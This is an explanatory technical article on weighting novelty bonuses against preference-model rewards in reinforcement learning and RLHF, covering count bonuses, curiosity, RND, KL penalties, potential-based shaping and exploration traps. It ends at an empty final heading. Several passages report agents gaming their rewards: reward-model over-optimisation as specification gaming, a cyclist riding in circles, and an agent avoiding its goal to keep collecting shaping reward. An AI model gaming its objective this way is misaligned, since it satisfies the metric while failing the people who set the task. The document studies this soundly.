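# Weighting novelty rewards against a learned preference model in reinforcement learning

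## Novelty bonuses, preference models and the sum that joins them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In many tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent acting more or less at random never receives one to learn from. For such tasks, designers often add a novelty bonus, a second reward that the agent computes for itself whenever it encounters something unfamiliar. The bonus weight is a number that sets how much this bonus counts relative to the task reward.

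The agent maximises its return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with the later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and at γ = 0.999, for 90%. Discounting is usually simpler for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so there is only one reward and no need to discount it.

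The reward for the task itself is the extrinsic reward. It can come from the environment, as points do in a video game. It can come from a program that checks answers, which makes it a verifiable reward: *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) pays a language model 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Or it can come from a preference model, a neural network that designers fit to people's comparisons of outputs. The novelty bonus, by contrast, is an intrinsic reward, and the agent trains on the two together:

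r = r_ext + λ·r_int

Here λ is the bonus weight, though notation varies. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses β instead of λ. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, weight the bonus by λ and the extrinsic reward by 1 − λ. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, multiply the extrinsic reward by 2 and the bonus by 1. Only the ratio of the two coefficients matters, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Coefficients of 2 and 1 are therefore equivalent to λ = 0.5.

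### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman that counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, written N(s,a), and adds λ/√N(s,a) to the estimated reward for taking it again. The error in an average of n noisy observations shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimate for that action could still be. At a count of 4 the bonus is half what it was at 1, and at 100 it is a tenth. Some papers use 1/n instead, which fades faster, perhaps too fast. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) that no algorithm whose bonus stays below a multiple of 1/n can guarantee near-optimal learning.

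Tallies stop working when states hardly ever repeat, and the screen of a video game rarely shows exactly the same pixels twice. Nearly every count is then zero, and every state looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues get round this with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which gives each screen image a probability based on the images so far. Call that probability ρ just before the model trains on the image, and ρ′ just after. If the model were a plain tally, with N̂ sightings of this image among n̂ images in all, the two numbers would be

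ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1),

and solving the pair for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

An image has a pseudo-count of 1 if its probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101, and a pseudo-count of 50 if it rises from 50/100 to 51/101. Training on a familiar image barely changes the model, so the image gets a high pseudo-count and a low bonus. Training on one image also raises the probability of similar images, so they share counts, which they would not do in a plain tally.

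The bonus in their Atari experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. It equals 0.5 for a wholly new image, whose pseudo-count is 0, about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 at 100. They chose λ = 0.05 from a coarse sweep. To check the pseudo-counts, they had an agent repeatedly walk a chicken across the road in the game Freeway. The pseudo-count for a completed crossing was almost zero the first time and then grew, on average, linearly with the true count, though it remained a fraction of that count.

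### Predicting what comes next

Another kind of bonus measures surprise. The agent uses a model to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the bonus is the size of the prediction error. If the model predicts the next image pixel by pixel, the agent also earns a bonus for watching irrelevant things that move unpredictably. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching them.

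Their remedy, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, makes its predictions about features instead of pixels. It has two parts. An inverse model first turns each observation s into a list of numbers, φ(s), and then guesses from φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) which action the agent took in between. Training on that guess pushes φ to keep whatever the agent's actions affect. It gives φ no reason to encode the leaves, which carry no clue about the action. A forward model then takes φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ and produces a prediction, φ̂(sₜ₊₁), of the next features. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and what arrives:

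r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Pathak and colleagues add this straight to the extrinsic reward, so their scaling factor η does the work of λ.

The bonus shrinks with familiarity because the forward model trains on the transitions the agent passes through, so each visit to a corridor makes it easier to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the bonus as surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability that the forward model gave to the features that then appeared. Squared error is the special case in which the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width.

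On a maze task where the only reward lay 270 steps from the start, Pathak and colleagues found that an ordinary agent averaged 0% and the same agent with the curiosity bonus averaged 100%. With the goal 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, and the ordinary one never succeeded. The features also filtered out noise. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in the 270-step task, the agent with the module still reached a perfect score, while the version that predicted pixels did much worse.

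In the same paper, an agent trained with curiosity alone on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then on the third, where it could not get past a hard spot. It had already learned to predict everything before that spot, so its bonus fell nearly to zero. With no other reward to train on, it ended up playing worse than when it started that level.

### Copying a random network

Random network distillation, or RND, drops the prediction of the future altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues take a neural network f, fill it with random weights and never train it. A second network f̂, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the output of the first. The bonus for arriving in a state s′ is the squared error of the copy:

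r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

In each round, the agent acts, records the predictor's error in copying the random network's output at every state it reaches, and updates its policy on the extrinsic reward and the bonus. The predictor then trains on the same observations. The random network's outputs are meaningless, but the predictor can match them only on inputs similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a state unlike those the agent has visited before.

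Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: the predictor has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks information or capacity, or training failed to find the best fit. Only the first is novelty. A bonus based on predicting the next state also rewards randomness, which is why some bonuses never fade. RND avoids this because f always returns the same output for the same input, and a suitably designed predictor can match it.

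A good enough predictor could learn to copy f everywhere, including in states the agent has never seen, which would wipe out the bonus. The RND paper tests for this with images of handwritten digits. The predictor trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell steadily as the number of examples rose. Ordinary training therefore did not generalise enough to erase the bonus, though it may do so over a long run. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names this gradual disappearance as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, the other being its sensitivity to how the designer initialises the random network. While it lasts, the bonus is a strong signal. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play, agents that trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found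 more than half of the first level's 24 rooms.

### Novelty, entropy and diversity

Papers on exploration also reward randomness in the policy and variety among outputs, and it is easy to take either for novelty.

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It depends only on the current policy, not on what the agent has already seen. An agent that presses buttons at random in the first room of a game still has maximum policy entropy after an hour, when it is seeing nothing new. An agent can also earn a large novelty bonus with zero policy entropy, by walking with complete certainty through a door it has never used. One system can reward both with separate weights, as in the RND experiments, which use a coefficient of 1 for the novelty bonus and 0.001 for policy entropy.

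State entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits over the states of its environment, so it is much closer to a visit count than its name suggests. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe PEBBLE, an algorithm that maximises state entropy at the very start of training so that the human who will judge the agent has varied behaviour to compare.

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs. If a language model answers one prompt ten times, the diversity of the answers depends on how much they differ from one another, regardless of what the model produced before. A model can be diverse without being novel if it cycles through ten different stock answers that it has given thousands of times. Training on reward alone tends to reduce diversity because, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out, the best policy for a fixed reward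 generates only the small set of texts with the highest reward.

### Fitting a model to comparisons

No program can check whether a summary is good or a backflip elegant, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a reward out of such judgements. They showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and fitted a neural network to the choices. The network gives each clip a score, and the scores have to explain who picked what. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

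P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person picks A, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one.

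The method is the same for language models, with texts in place of clips. Engineers usually take an existing language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for this kind of training.

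Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the preference model's scores, which matters when adding another term to them. Adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. A score of 3 is thus neither good nor bad until someone sets the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

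A one-point difference in a preference model's scores multiplies the odds of preference by about 2.7, so the size of a point reflects how consistent the judges were as well as how much they cared. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) make this explicit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by dividing the gap in true reward by a noise scale. If two groups of annotators have the same tastes but one is half as noisy, the scores fitted to its choices will lie twice as far apart. Some designers then rescale the scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalised their preference model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the original language model's outputs, which ties the unit to the spread of scores across those outputs.

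### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preference model's score as the extrinsic reward. Training usually starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good human-written responses. People compare pairs of outputs, engineers fit the preference model to those comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of high-scoring responses. The algorithm is usually Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in any one update. A preference model is called frozen if it stays fixed throughout policy training, and refreshed if engineers keep retraining it on comparisons of the policy's newest outputs. Christiano and colleagues refreshed theirs and reported that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

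Hardly anyone trains on the score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a charge for straying from the reference policy, the model at the start of preference training:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

x is the prompt, y the response, r the preference model's score and β the penalty coefficient. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. This divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *REBEL* (2024) uses β = 0.05 for Reddit summaries. At that value, a summary that has become 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23 points. On the plain Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 0.23 points corresponds to a 56% preference instead of 50%. The score arrives once, at the end of the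 response, but implementations commonly spread the penalty over the tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β could end up with quite different divergences from the reference policy. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. Their controller raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when below, by at most 2% per update.

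Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to those the preference model was trained on, where the data gives its scores some support.

That second purpose puts the KL penalty in conflict with a novelty bonus, because the penalty discourages the unfamiliar behavior that the bonus rewards. To reduce this conflict, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weakening the penalty at tokens where the original model was uncertain. The two terms do not simply cancel, because a novelty bonus depends on what the agent has met so far and fades with repetition, while the KL penalty is measured against a fixed reference policy. A response that was improbable at the start therefore receives the same penalty on its thousandth appearance as on its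 first, as long as the policy still gives it the same probability.

### The sum in RLHF

With a novelty bonus added, the full reward in RLHF reads

R = r_pref − β·log(π/π_ref) + λ·r_int

where r_pref is the preference model's score. The danger in the first term is over-optimisation: training a policy so hard against a preference model that the model's score keeps rising while the quality people would judge the outputs to have falls. The first of these two quantities is the proxy score and the second the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the effect as a special case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective and misses the point.

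The weight λ is the amount of extrinsic reward the designer would give up for one more unit of novelty. The two have no common unit, since novelty may be measured as squared error in predicting a random network's output, and extrinsic reward as points in a game or log-odds of a human choice. Even with a reliable game score, researchers have set the weights roughly. In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues gave the extrinsic reward a weight of 1.0 and the bonus 0.01 "without any tuning", and left the best way to combine the two for later work.

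Unlike a game score, which is read directly from the game, a preference score is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. The estimate has the least data to support it in unfamiliar states, which is where a novelty bonus sends the policy. This makes it hard to choose how to weight the two, because the preference score is most likely to be wrong where the novelty bonus is largest.

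## What the weight on a novelty bonus stands for

A designer who adds λ·r_int to the reward may mean one of three things by λ. It may be a safety margin, sized to cover how wrong the agent's estimates could be. It may be the strength of guidance that should speed up learning without changing the agent's final behavior. Or it may be how much the designer values variety for its own sake. The formula is the same in all three cases, but the appropriate size of λ differs, and so does whether the bonus should ever disappear.

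### A margin for estimation error

An agent choosing among slot machines with unknown average payoffs can miss the best one for good if it always plays the machine with the best average so far, because a few unlucky payouts can stop it from ever trying the best machine again. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) builds on an older remedy called interval estimation. The agent puts a confidence interval around each machine's average and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. As long as the intervals contain the true averages, the chosen machine is close to the best if its interval is narrow, and playing it will narrow the interval if it is wide.

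On this reading the novelty bonus is the upper half of the interval, and it shrinks as c/√n after n tries. Suppose a familiar action has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries, and a new one 0.5 over 4 tries. With the bonus added, they score

familiar: 0.6 + c/√100 = 0.6 + 0.1c

new: 0.5 + c/√4 = 0.5 + 0.5c

so the agent picks the new action only if c exceeds 0.25.

Statistical theory offers a way to choose c. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than c/√n is at most exp(−2c²). At c = 0.25 that bound is 88%, so the bonus provides almost no margin. Lowering the bound to 5% takes c = 1.22, and the new action then scores 1.11 against 0.72 for the familiar one. If the new action keeps averaging 0.5, the agent keeps choosing it until it has tried it about 30 times in total. By then the bonus has shrunk enough,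 with c still at 1.22, that the agent returns to the familiar action.

Other algorithms of this kind, called upper-confidence-bound methods, raise c over time. UCB1, for example, sets c to √(2 ln t) after t total tries, so that the agent eventually retries an action it dropped after bad luck.

Strehl and Littman's count-based algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), carries the idea over to environments with many states. Besides the visit count n(s,a), the agent keeps the average reward R̂(s,a) and the observed frequency T̂ of each next state. From these it computes the value of each action, Q, by solving

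Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ·Σ T̂(s′|s,a)·max Q(s′,a′) + λ/√n(s,a)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. It then takes the action with the highest Q. Since the value of each state feeds into the values of the states before it, the agent will cross familiar ground to reach a place it knows little about.

The margin must now be wider. With rewards between 0 and 1, a state can be worth up to 1/(1−γ), and a wrong estimate of where an action leads can shift the agent's valuation by a large part of that range. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the wider range multiplies c by 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 the 1.22 above becomes 122. Bellemare and colleagues used λ = 0.05 on Atari, a value no calculation of this sort would have produced, so a practical weight on a count bonus may have the form of a confidence margin without being one.

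Strehl and Littman prove that MBIE-EB is "PAC-MDP", which means that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best one stays below a polynomial in the size of the problem. The guarantee doesn't limit when those steps happen, because an agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its environment and will make its mistakes there when it arrives.

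The novelty bonus already fades in places the agent has visited often, which is a reason not to lower its weight λ on a schedule. Cutting λ to zero after a fixed number of steps would also remove the bonus from places the agent reaches late, where its estimates are as poor as they were elsewhere at the start.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can backfire. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned a reward for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned the reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading away.

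Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are safe from this. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

F(s,s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Add these payments up along any path, with the usual discounting, and they cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't control, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If the episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) also remains, and designers remove it by setting the potential to zero at the end. For the cyclist, the potential would be closeness to the goal. Riding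 towards the goal would then earn a reward, riding away would bring a penalty of about the same size, and riding in a full circle would give no net gain.

Multiplying the potential by λ multiplies the leftover term by λ and changes nothing else, so the best policy is the same at λ = 1,000 as at λ = 0. On this reading, λ never has to fall, and its size affects only how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora later showed that this kind of shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial value estimates, which experience then corrects. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the right action at each step earns zero on average and every wrong action earns less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

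Most novelty bonuses lack this guarantee. They depend on the agent's whole history, and no later penalty cancels them out. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* notes that visit counts, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, RND and empowerment, which rewards an agent for having influence over its future, can all change which policy is best. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, notes the same of intrinsic rewards in general but adds that they help exploration in practice. According to Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, two more recent bonuses, E3B and NovelD, also lack the guarantee. E3B rewards observations unlike the others in the current episode, and NovelD rewards moving from familiar territory into less familiar territory.

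*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced PBIM, a method that converts such bonuses into a potential-based form. It adds each bonus when the agent earns it, then subtracts all of them on the last step of the episode. The amount subtracted has to be larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 earned 100 steps before the end means subtracting 2.7. An agent with perfect foresight would ignore such a bonus. The follow-up paper by Forbes and colleagues agrees, and explains that PBIM works because the subtraction comes so late that the agent is slow to connect it with the bonus. In two small test environments, PBIM kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up their training.

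*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied PBIM to RND in Montezuma's Revenge, a large environment with long episodes. The PBIM agents never scored a point. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps before the end of an episode becomes a penalty of about 23,000. A related method, which takes each bonus back after a fixed delay, did best with a delay of one step but still scored significantly less than plain RND.

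The simplest way to restore the original best policy is to lower λ steadily to zero. The same paper tested this, reaching zero halfway through training. The agent did well early on, but its score dropped as λ approached zero and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues attribute the good start to luck, because λ happened to pass through values that worked better than the standard setting of 1. Another method also learned faster when they started it at half the standard weight.

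The paper's own method, ADOPS, uses the agent's running estimates of how much task reward and how much bonus each action will bring. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would otherwise make a worse action look better or a better action look worse. Because those estimates are poor at first, one version phases in the correction gradually. Over 20 runs, this version beat plain RND (p = 0.038). The margin was modest and came from a single game, but this was the only method in the comparison that kept the guarantee and improved on the bonus it started from.

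These failures share a cause, which is that the guarantee concerns the policy an agent would have if it learned perfectly, and real agents learn imperfectly. Malegaonkar and colleagues show this in their MysteryPath environment, where the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error and remember it. They added a penalty of 1/128 for every step off the path, which doesn't change the best policy. Without a bonus, all six neural networks they trained fell to a success rate of 0%. With E3B, a bonus that has no guarantee, the five networks that had a memory reached between 17% and 58%. The same bonus did harm when the task already gave a reward for each step of progress, and cut one network's success rate from 75% to 61%.

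### Bonuses and the value of information

If a bonus is guidance, it should guide the agent towards something valuable. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, work out what that is by imagining an agent that accounts for its own future learning when it plans. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the state includes both the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. A learning algorithm is a policy in this larger problem, and the best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

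In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating brings a reward of 21. A nearby bush has better food 10% of the time, and going there carries a penalty of 5. The trip can be worthwhile despite those odds, because the caterpillar can stay at the bush if it finds food and return to the weed for good if it doesn't. Many standard learning algorithms undervalue this kind of exploration because they value each action as if they would never learn anything more.

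Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The value of information is how much more that situation is worth because of what the agent has learned. Searching an empty part of a maze adds to the value of information because it leaves less to search. Watching television may supply far more data but adds nothing if none of it helps the agent get more reward.

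On this account, a novelty bonus is a stand-in for the value of information, and the weight λ is the rate at which the designer converts visit counts or squared errors into future task reward. The right rate can hardly be constant, because it depends on what the agent could still do with what it learns. It should drop to zero once nothing the agent could learn would change its behaviour.

The cancelling sum works here too. The potential φ may now depend on the whole history h, and the bonus is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). Lidayan and colleagues prove that every bonus of this form preserves the best learning algorithm, and that no other form does so in every environment. For an ordinary agent, which learns one policy for one environment, they also require that φ never decrease and that it have an upper limit. After some point in training, φ can then rise only by a negligible amount, so the bonus can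 no longer change the agent's choices.

The test uses 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 when pulled. When the potential is the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tries more levers than it would without a bonus, then settles on the rewarded one. A second agent instead gets a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. Ten different levers in a row have an entropy of 2.3 nats, so the bonus is 23 per step, while pulling the rewarded lever every time gives only 10. This agent keeps switching between the rewarded lever and the others, and ends up with a higher total, including the bonus, but a lower task reward.

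Bonuses based on measures that accumulate, such as the number of distinct states visited or the total information gained, meet the conditions once the designer rewrites them as a change in potential. Prediction error and policy entropy do not, because they rise and fall with the agent's latest behaviour. The usual λ/√n bonus is not a change in potential either, but in a world with a finite number of states its influence shrinks toward zero as the visit counts grow.

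A test on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, shows how much the choice of potential matters. When the agent was rewarded for its current distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward. Using that distance as an ordinary potential didn't change which policy was best, but it also didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back. The agent reached the goal sooner when the potential was the greatest distance it had reached so far.

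### Variety as part of the goal

Some designers want variety for its own sake. A music recommender, for example, is worse if it keeps suggesting the same songs, even when it has nothing left to learn about the listener. In such cases, λ represents how much task reward the designer would give up for more variety. A policy that scores lower on r_ext alone may be the right policy, and there is no reason to reduce λ.

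Lidayan and colleagues considered the agent that kept switching levers a failure because they wanted task reward. Someone who wanted varied lever-pulling, and would accept less task reward to get it, would consider the same agent a success. No theorem can settle which of them is right, because they want different things. A bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged is therefore desirable as guidance but defective as an expression of preference.

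A lasting preference for variety also needs a different kind of bonus. A bonus of λ/√n shrinks as n grows, so the agent soon has little reason to vary what it does. A bonus for variety in its recent behaviour, such as the entropy of the last ten pulls, doesn't shrink in this way. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) points out that λ can also act as the Lagrange multiplier on a required minimum amount of exploration, so designers who think in terms of such a requirement can arrive at the same sum.

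### The noisy TV

A television that shows random pictures is the standard hard case for novelty bonuses, because the pictures are always new but there is nothing to learn from them. Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze for their large-scale study of curiosity and found that an agent with a prediction-error bonus could get stuck watching it. Forbes and colleagues mention a programmer who unintentionally ran into a version of this problem with the bushes in Pokémon while training an agent to play the game.

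The harm the television does depends on how the bonus fades. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can watch television instead and receive only the bonus. If the bonus is λ/√n, where n counts visits to the television, it averages 0.186λ over the first 100 visits and 0.02λ over the first 10,000. At λ = 10, the average is 1.86 per step over the first 100 visits, which is more than the task gives, but only 0.2 over the first 10,000. A larger λ makes the distraction last longer, but the bonus eventually falls below the task reward for any λ.

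Now suppose the bonus is λ times a prediction error that stays at 0.3 per step, because random pictures never become predictable. The agent then earns more reward by watching than by working whenever λ exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and more experience doesn't change that.

If the bonus is a margin for estimation error, the second agent's margin is badly designed. A margin should cover only uncertainty that more data can remove, which Caron and colleagues distinguish from randomness that no amount of data will remove. They prove that bonuses based on information gain, meaning how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment, go to zero as the agent becomes sure of how the environment works.

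If the bonus is guidance in potential form, the television is harmless at any λ. Suppose the television has a potential of 10, everything else has a potential of zero, and γ = 0.99. The agent receives 9.9 when it arrives and loses 0.1 on every step it stays. Over an endless stay, the discounted losses exactly cancel the gain. Lidayan and colleagues sketch how to convert the curiosity bonus along these lines, using two parts. One is an ordinary potential for unfamiliar-looking states. The other rewards the agent when its model's accuracy on a fixed set of test transitions reaches a new high, and random pictures cannot keep producing new highs indefinitely.

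If λ represents how much the designer values variety, an agent that watches random pictures forever is doing what the designer asked for. Most designers would reject that result, because they wanted a particular kind of variety, in songs, stories or solutions, and the bonus measured a different kind.

A bonus that fades as visit counts rise is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the counts depend on which states are treated as the same. If the agent counts pictures instead of visits to the television, every new picture has a count of one and the bonus stays at λ. Lidayan and colleagues call this the "infinite TV" problem. RND has it too. It can handle a television that switches at random between a few pictures, but not one with an endless supply. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents that had used up the easy novelty sought out danger, which RND's developers called "dancing with skulls".

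### An alarm that may never ring

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a subtler trap than the television, an environment where an agent can go wrong even if the bonus fades properly and λ is carefully chosen.

A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the agent switches the machine on, it makes an irreversible choice between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, it immediately learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display stays dark from then on. If it plays, it is never told whether the alarm will ring, but the display responds to its button presses with digits and colours. The colours are random, and the agent already knows the rule that produces them, which doesn't depend on whether or when the alarm will ring. In both modes, the agent will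 notice the alarm if it rings.

To judge which choice explores better, Viteri and colleagues ask whether one agent's records would be enough to forge another's. The forger may use random numbers but doesn't know what the alarm will do, and the forgery must have the right probabilities in every possible world. An agent that inspected can forge the records of one that played by copying its own alarm readings and generating the display's output from the known rule. An agent that played can't do the reverse, because after any finite silence the alarm may still be about to ring or may never ring, so the agent has to guess the missing answer. Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration. If an agent inspects with probability s, the error in the forgery is (1 − s)/2, which is zero for an agent that always inspects and one half for an agent that never does.

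Several well-known bonuses nevertheless make play the best choice:

- A count bonus of the pseudo-count type, equal to 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has seen N times before, favours play over any horizon of 64 steps or more. The active display keeps producing several different observations, and the dark one produces the same observation over and over. Over 100 steps, always pressing the same play button earns about 30, and inspecting earns barely more than 20 at best.
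- The surprisal bonus, −log p, favours play at every discount factor below 1. Each reading of the active display is worth one bit because of its random colour, however long the agent has been watching.
- Empowerment favours play at every discount factor too, because the agent's buttons control the digits on an active display and do nothing to a dark one.

Bonuses for spreading behaviour widely do no better in similar small examples. In one of these examples, every policy that maximises the entropy of the states it visits skips the informative state and settles in an uninformative one.

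No choice of λ repairs this. Let A be the extra task reward that an agent can expect from inspecting, and let Δ be the extra bonus it can expect from playing, which is positive for all the bonuses in the list. Inspecting then comes out ahead by

A − λΔ

Lowering λ reduces the damage the bonus does, and setting λ = 0 eliminates it, but no positive λ makes the bonus push the agent towards inspecting. If the task reward is too sparse to supply A, which is the usual reason for adding a bonus, every positive λ leads to play. The weight sets how strongly the agent pursues what the bonus measures, which here is activity on a display.

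Bonuses based on the agent's beliefs do better. The agent starts with a probability for each possible world, updates those probabilities after every observation, and earns a bonus for the change. Viteri and colleagues compare four ways of measuring that change, and all four favour inspection in the alarm environment at every discount factor below 1. The measures differ in a second example, where one action reveals four unknown bits at once and another reveals three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Measured as information, the first action earns 4 bits and the second earns 3. Measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because each of its three updates adds 1. An agent with that bonus therefore prefers the second action, even though it learns less and takes more steps.

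Information gain and the Brier score, which adds up squared changes in probability, avoid this fault. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, the undiscounted total of either measure rises with every strict improvement in exploration. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm environment, because the delay can be any whole number and so there are infinitely many possible worlds. The undiscounted total in that environment is 2 bits for every policy, including those that never inspect.

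That tie also shows how strict their standard is. They give an alarm that never rings a prior probability of one half and make each further delay half as likely as the one before. After ten silent readings, an agent that chose to play would put the chance of a later ring at about 1 in 1,000, so averaged over the prior, it has lost almost nothing by not inspecting. The error of one half arises in the worst case, when the alarm is set to ring later than the agent has waited. A designer who worries about rare, late events should care about that error, though one who trusts the prior may reasonably accept it.

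The theorem applies to policies that maximise the bonus perfectly and beliefs that follow the laws of probability exactly, over a supplied list of worlds. Neural networks only approximate such beliefs. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds, finite or not, and show that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. Where the theorem applies, λ is the reward for each bit the agent learns about the environment. The agent cannot learn more bits than it was missing at the start, which limits the total bonus it can expect. With 16 equally likely worlds, it is missing 4 bits, so it can expect to collect at most 4λ over its lifetime.

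## Setting the weight when the task reward can be trusted

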